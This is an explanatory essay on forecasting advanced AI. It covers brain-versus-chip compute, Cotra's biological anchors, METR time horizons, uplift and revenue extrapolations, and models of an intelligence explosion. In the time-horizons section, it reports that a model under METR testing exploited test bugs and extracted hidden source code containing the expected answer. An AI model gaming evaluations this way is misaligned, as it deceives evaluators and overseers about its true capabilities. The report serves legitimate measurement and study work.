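A single AI chip now performs more operations per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. *AI Chip Wars* (2026), a website that tracks the chipmaker Nvidia, lists the company's B200 chip at 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 2.3 times the speed of the older H100. Matching the top of Carlsmith's range would take about 45 B200s.

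The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, that is 1.5×10²¹ FLOP/s. This is more than the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thought very unlikely to be necessary, and close to the figure from the 10-million-parameter network. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters less than it did in 2020. It still affects how many brains' worth of computing a company can buy, but on almost all of these estimates a company can buy at least one.

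Matching the brain also takes memory. Moravec guessed that each synapse stores about one byte, so 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take more than a thousand of them to hold that much. Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would match the brain in the 2020s. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 worth of H100 performs about 2.2×10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly a fifth of what Moravec thought a brain needed. His forecast was close on speed for one made in the 1990s, but much too optimistic about memory.

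The comparison so far covers running a trained mind, and the computation needed to train one is counted separately. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ between birth and the age of 32. Across Carlsmith's range, the total is between 10²² and 10²⁶.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is as much computation as 500 human upbringings at the central estimate, or five at the top of Carlsmith's range. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 upbringings. At full speed, Colossus 2 could do one upbringing's worth of arithmetic in about 11 minutes.

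Yet Grok 4 could not do everything an educated adult can. The brain may do more computing than the central estimate suggests, or learn more from each operation. Evolution may also have built in much of what a brain would otherwise have to learn after birth. Computing power has not been enough by itself. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

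### Cotra's forecast from biology

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used such comparisons to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI, assuming that computing power was the main obstacle. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), was probably the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s.

Cotra did not know how much computing the training would take, so she considered several analogies with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives the typical requirement under each anchor and the weight she gave that anchor.

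| Anchor | What training is like | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child growing up, to the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
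| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The lifetime figure is far above the 10²⁴ calculated earlier, partly because Cotra expected engineers' first attempts to be less efficient than nature. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

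The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Guessing the next word gives feedback almost at once, but it might take years to learn whether a plan for running a company worked. A thousandfold longer horizon raises the total computation needed several hundredfold, and Cotra regarded the horizon's length as the largest uncertainty in her report.

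To turn FLOP estimates into a date, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Combining these trends with the anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

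Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the whole method unsound, because the amount of computing that biology used does not determine how much a different algorithm would need. Carlsmith's report compares this to building a brick bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a new approach that would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Paul Christiano, thought the brain's methods were probably close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks, which would make the brain a better guide to how much computing a machine needs for those tasks.

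*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews the forecast. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared, and progress had come mostly from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. But 2050 already looked too late. Cotra's largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%.

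Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it would be a broader and harder target. Later research found instead that algorithms improved faster on harder tasks, where researchers had not yet used up the easy gains. Cotra had said that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any of her other main inputs.

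By a rough calculation, the difference in growth rates moves the forecast by about ten years. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor was about 300 billion times that. According to the essay, Cotra's model assumed that "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 21 years, until 2041. At the actual rate of about 10.7-fold, it would take 11 years, until 2031. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030.

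That does not confirm the model. The new growth rates are measurements, but the anchors are still guesses, and only the lowest has been tested much. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in Cotra's terms. This is ten times her figure for the lifetime anchor, yet Grok 4 did not transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. The next lowest anchor requires about a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4's training.

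### Why machines need not stop at the human level

Kelly asked why people assume that the limit of intelligence lies far above us, when humans may already be at or near it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy limited the size of the human brain. Evolution also had no reason to make people good at algebraic number theory. It would be a strange coincidence if a brain that developed under those constraints were also the best that physics allows. Machines have already exceeded the human limit in chess and Go, where they can compete directly with people.

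Machines also have several advantages that do not depend on a better design for thinking.

**Speed.** *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural pulse, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. That figure describes what the hardware permits, and today's language models are nowhere near it. They typically write tens of words a second, while people read three or four, so the advantage is closer to tenfold. They are slower because each new word requires a calculation through the entire network, and moving the numbers in and out of memory takes time.

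The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least about a millisecond to cross the brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres. Signals can therefore cross a machine the size of a warehouse faster than they cross a brain, and childbirth doesn't limit the machine's size. Meta expects to have a data centre more than twice as powerful as Colossus 2 by January 2028, according to Epoch AI.

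More computing does not bring a proportional gain in ability, however. Epoch AI's index of AI ability has risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, while the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Kelly noticed the same pattern in 2017 and argued that only the effort going into AI was growing exponentially. This is a fair objection to the expectation that twice the hardware will produce twice the intelligence. But index points do not measure usefulness, and a small improvement can be very valuable if it lets a machine finish a job without help.

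**Copying.** A newly qualified surgeon has spent years learning what older surgeons already know. Moravec noted that software avoids this because each customer's copy is "born" fully educated. Training a model also takes far more computing than using it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took a billion times as much computing to train as to classify one picture. A company with enough computing to train a model can therefore usually run a great many copies. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could run about 1.5 million of them, provided it had enough memory.

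Identical copies of a neural network can pool what they learn, which Geoffrey Hinton regards as one of the most important differences between digital minds and our own. Suppose two copies study different subjects. Each ends up with a list of small changes to its weights. Because a given weight plays the same part in both copies, a computer can average the two lists and apply the result to both, and each then has much of what the other learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into words, which is slow and loses a lot. AI companies already pool learning this way during training, when thousands of chips work through different data and combine the results. If a model's weights stay fixed after release, pooling no longer helps, because its copies learn nothing lasting from their work.

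**Memory.** A computer can store a book exactly, keep it for decades and make a backup. It can also save a complete copy of a trained neural network before an experiment and restore it if the experiment goes wrong. Human memory is large, but people forget and misremember, and their memories are lost when they die.

### What brains still do better

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts a single AI chip at around 1,000. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, the brain does about 20 times as much computing per watt as a B200 chip. At the top of his range the ratio is about 2,000, and at the bottom the chip is more efficient.

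The difference is much larger for learning. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over 32 years. Training Grok 4 on chips that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draw 1,000 watts would take at least 140 million kilowatt-hours, or 25,000 times as much.

The brain's energy efficiency is an advantage, but it gives human workers little protection against competition from machines. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-watt chip uses about ten cents of electricity an hour, far less than any human wage. The chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the price of hardware matters more than the power bill. Epoch AI reports that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Total demand for electricity is a more serious constraint, because companies are installing chips faster than efficiency improves.

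People also learn from far less data. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself during training. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The gap is wider for language. A person who read at normal speed for eight hours a day would read about a billion words in thirty years, while the largest language models train on more than ten trillion. Counting only words somewhat exaggerates the gap, because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation.

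Evolution may explain some of the difference by giving the brain a head start, but that can't consist of detailed knowledge. Moravec pointed out that the human genome contains only a few billion bits. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses or more, so genes can supply a good way of learning and a rough plan of the brain, but not a full list of its connections.

How much this matters depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero needed many more games than a person, but it could play them quickly and cheaply, and it became much better than any human player. Nobody can run millions of clinical trials or start millions of companies for practice. People should keep their advantage for longer in work where each example is slow and expensive to obtain.

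### Objections to greater-than-human intelligence

Kelly also denies that intelligence lies on a single scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will perform worse than specialists. Machines as a group can outperform any human at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

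In the exchange with Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument about IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can calculate a general score. Pinker compares it to the overall score in a pentathlon, which is useful for ranking athletes but doesn't explain how bodies work or how to design a superathlete who would score much higher.

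A definition of superintelligence based on performance needs no single scale, so it avoids most of this problem. Kelly's trade-off between specialists and generalists would still matter, but it is weaker for software than for physical machines. A crane can't become a racing car, but one data centre can run separate programs for chemistry, law and engineering, and pass work between them in a fraction of a second. Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that any one device could play music, send letters and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have been right that each task was hard, but a computer can now do all three.

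Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without experiments on living cells, and the processes in those cells take time. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than real processes only by leaving something out, and someone has to check them against reality.

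This puts a firm limit on speed. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and four of those years are spent waiting for trial results. A machine that did everything else instantly would make the process 2.5 times faster, however intelligent it was. A better scientist could also choose more informative experiments or run more at once, which would shorten the wait without removing it. Mathematics and much of programming need few physical experiments, so the limit matters little there. Human scientists face the same waits, so the limit doesn't prevent a machine from being far better than they are.

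In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, which limits prediction in a way that no experiment can fix. If errors double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A superintelligence could not forecast next year's storms, and it may be unable to forecast wars and stock markets that far ahead either. But acting well often doesn't require a long forecast. A sailor keeps correcting course without predicting every wave, and a machine that noticed changes sooner and reacted faster would have an advantage even where nobody could predict far ahead.

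The last objection comes from how AI performs at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on its index. Evidently, a model can do very well on tests and still have weaknesses that would be unacceptable in an employee.

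AI's abilities are uneven, which is a strong reason to distrust any claim that it has reached the human level based on a difficult exam it has passed. The unevenness also delays the point when AI could replace people entirely, since a job may depend on the one thing AI does badly. But it makes a long pause at the human level less likely. Human-level AI has to match people even at the tasks it does worst, and by the time it does, its strongest abilities will probably have been far beyond the human level for years.

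## Dates from measured trends in AI ability

Cotra's forecast depended on guesses about how much computing a mind needs. Forecasters can avoid those guesses by measuring what AI can do each year and extending the trend to some milestone. Most tests are unsuitable for this because models go from failing them to scoring almost perfectly within a few years.

### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a scale that can measure higher levels of ability. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It is not how long an AI can work by itself. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

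METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains. The curve has this form:

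p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a task a quarter as long as h gives p = 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of three hours.

These percentages are averages over tasks of very different difficulty. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

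The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models' horizons on a larger set of tasks. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
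| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, so it slightly more than tripled each year. METR's January 2026 figures show faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the horizon would grow 17-fold a year.

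Newer models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because the January set of 228 tasks had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

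Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

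*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published in November and added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would shift a forecast by only about five months.

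The assumed growth rate matters more. Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6, AI reaches a month-long horizon in May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the dates are summer 2028 and summer 2030.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI a single ability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so an AI whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI uses the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the known scores.

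Some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, which makes it possible to place GPT-4 and a 2026 model on the same scale even if every test is either too hard for GPT-4 or too easy for the 2026 model. Exam boards use similar methods to compare candidates who sat different papers.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, the statistical model's assumptions determine how far apart two scores are, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. Epoch AI's office test in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) showed that a high score does not make an AI employable.

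Both the index and METR's horizons began to rise faster in 2024. Their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score. If companies got better at training models for such tasks in particular, both measures would rise faster.

### Extrapolating the speed-up from AI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to rely on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains why the group now prefers *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work.

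Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI contributes. If today's uplift is U₀, the milestone needs an uplift of U₁ and the doubling time is d, then:

wait = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for AI's contribution (the uplift minus one). That contribution would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these would take about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

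All three inputs are matters of judgment. The 2x is a compromise between a controlled study by METR, which found 1.04x to 1.2x, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4x. The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, the part above 1x, therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. One unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, caused part of the jump, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. The 20x is below the 32x from the group's more detailed model.

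Changing the inputs one at a time shows how fragile the date is.

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | late 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | 8.89 | spring 2030 |

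The date depends least on the uplift needed, since raising that from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. It depends heavily on the present uplift if that is close to 1. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x would be hard to notice in an office, but it moves the date by about a year.

The three forecasters also gave dates that accounted for other evidence, assuming that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

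In November, Lifland and colleagues used similar extrapolations to date a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. They got mid-2028 by extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI had automated.

### Extrapolating revenue

The August update also uses revenue to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. Up to August, the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing roughly tenfold a year. The forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, then works out when revenue will reach that level.

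To use made-up numbers, suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and the milestone corresponds to $1 trillion. Its revenue has to grow 20-fold, which takes 1.3 years if it grows tenfold a year and 1.9 years if it grows fivefold a year.

Revenue has the advantage that customers usually stop paying for tools that don't work, even if those tools do well on tests. But it measures coding ability less directly than uplift does, and it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company uses to serve customers instead of for research. Nobody has a good way to choose the target revenue, because a company could have an automated coder before it had sold much of the coder's work.

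Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at around $10 billion a year. Four more years of tenfold growth would take it to $100 trillion, nearly the output of the whole world economy. Lifland and his co-authors expected growth to slow, and their median estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year.

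Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. But each method depends on a guess about where the milestone lies, and he made all three guesses. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs without seeing one another's answers.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Real work is usually messier, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They did much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

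METR's own results show this contrast. In April 2026, METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program, where anyone can check the copy against the original. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

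*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A fixed gap delays a forecast without overturning it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if each took four months, or nearly three years if each took seven. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives this reply some support, because it found similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, although the horizons themselves differed.

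But Naam also found that the gap was widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated. Four months is a short period, and part of the gap may come from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into the extrapolated horizons. But if the gap keeps widening over the next year, dates based on test tasks will be much too early.

### What length of task would be enough

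Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not give a date for full automation, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Until early 2026, Kokotajlo assumed an 80% horizon of three years. He then cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, according to the AI Futures Project. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

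By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to the milestone. A year of work is not necessarily a single year-long task. METR, for example, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most real projects that last a year also need several people to work together, so it is unclear what success on a year-long test with one worker and fixed instructions would imply about them.

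Uplift partly avoids this difficulty because it measures how much faster the work gets done, which is what the company cares about. But uplift is hard to measure.

### Whether staff can judge their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI made the developers 19% slower. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

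If tasks take 19% longer with AI, uplift is about 0.84. Uplift minus one is then negative, and doubling a negative number never makes it positive, so it can't reach 19. The AI Futures Project's formula can therefore apply only once AI has started to speed up tasks.

By 2026 the tools had improved, but the experiment had become harder to run. METR's second study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. Developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part, since they would have to do some of their work without it. METR thought this made the estimate too low, and in February it announced a new design.

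METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

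That is the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from using AI. If Opus 4.6 by itself gave a 1.2x uplift on such work, and the two gains multiply, the total would be about 2.2x, close to the 2x that Kokotajlo assumed. But AI does best on tasks with an obvious measure of success, such as making a program run faster, so the uplift across a whole research job is probably smaller.

Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their own speed-up, but argues that the growth rate will still be about right unless the exaggeration has been increasing. This is reasonable, although enthusiasm may well have grown as the tools became popular. Even steady exaggeration would affect the starting point. If the true speed-up in August was 1.5x instead of 2x, the forecast needs one more doubling and moves back five months.

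### Trends that slow down or speed up

METR compared several curves using AI models released up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line. That does not rule out a slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where such a curve will level off.

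*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a reason to expect growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It links the fast progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a training program rewards success. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. However, METR's November update still found exponential progress in some abilities.

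Part of the past growth may also have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress after GPT-4 less impressive, but it does not explain the rise from two hours to 12 between o3 and Opus 4.6 in less than a year.

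The trend could also speed up. A person who can run a two-month project can usually run a four-month one, so each doubling of the horizon may need less new skill than the one before. AI may also be speeding up AI research, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests. A simple extrapolation leaves out both effects. If either is large, even the faster of the two growth rates would give dates that are too late.

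## Whether AI that does AI research would speed itself up

If AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Good expected this loop to cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which years of progress take months or less. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

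### A formula for the loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling S then doubles the amount of research done on the same chips, so research effort grows in proportion to S.

The number a measures the gain from extra effort: doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^a. If a is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, but a is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find: each doubling of S divides the rate of progress by 2^b. The percentage growth rate of S is therefore proportional to S^a / S^b, which is S^d, where d = a − b. Multiplying by S gives the speed at which S itself rises:

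speed of improvement = k × S^(1 + d)

Here k is a constant. Every time S doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^d, so the next doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long. The table shows the total time for different numbers of doublings if the first takes 12 months.

| Doublings of S | d = 0.5 | d = 0 | d = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 24 months | 29 months |
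| 5 | 34 months | 5 years | 11 years |
| 10 | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

When d is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so even infinitely many would take only about 41 months in total. When d is −0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

The formula implies that software would become infinitely good in 41 months, which is impossible. It stops applying when software gets close to the best that the hardware allows, or when a doubling would take less time than training a new model. Before then, a positive d still concentrates most of the progress in a short period. In the example, the first doubling takes a year, and doublings six to ten take six months in total.

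Most researchers estimate the ratio r = a/b instead of the difference. In the long run, software quality doubles r times for each doubling of research effort, and d is positive when r is above 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) compared research effort with progress in several kinds of software. It estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error.

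Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software could plausibly sustain an explosion without any new chips. In later work, Davidson put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. If a is 1, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress soon almost stops. At 3.6, the whole series of doublings would end in about two and a half years. The published estimates are therefore compatible with both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

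They also come from periods when people did the research. Companies usually hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

The formula applies only once AI does all the research, which it does not yet do in late 2026. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. But AI could speed up a company's research long before it replaces the researchers.

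### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

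METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reproduced METR's chart, in which the yearly rise in Anthropic's scores goes from about 15 points to about 29. METR estimates the acceleration at 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1x to 2.9x.

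When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, but that the unreleased internal models make this hard to believe.

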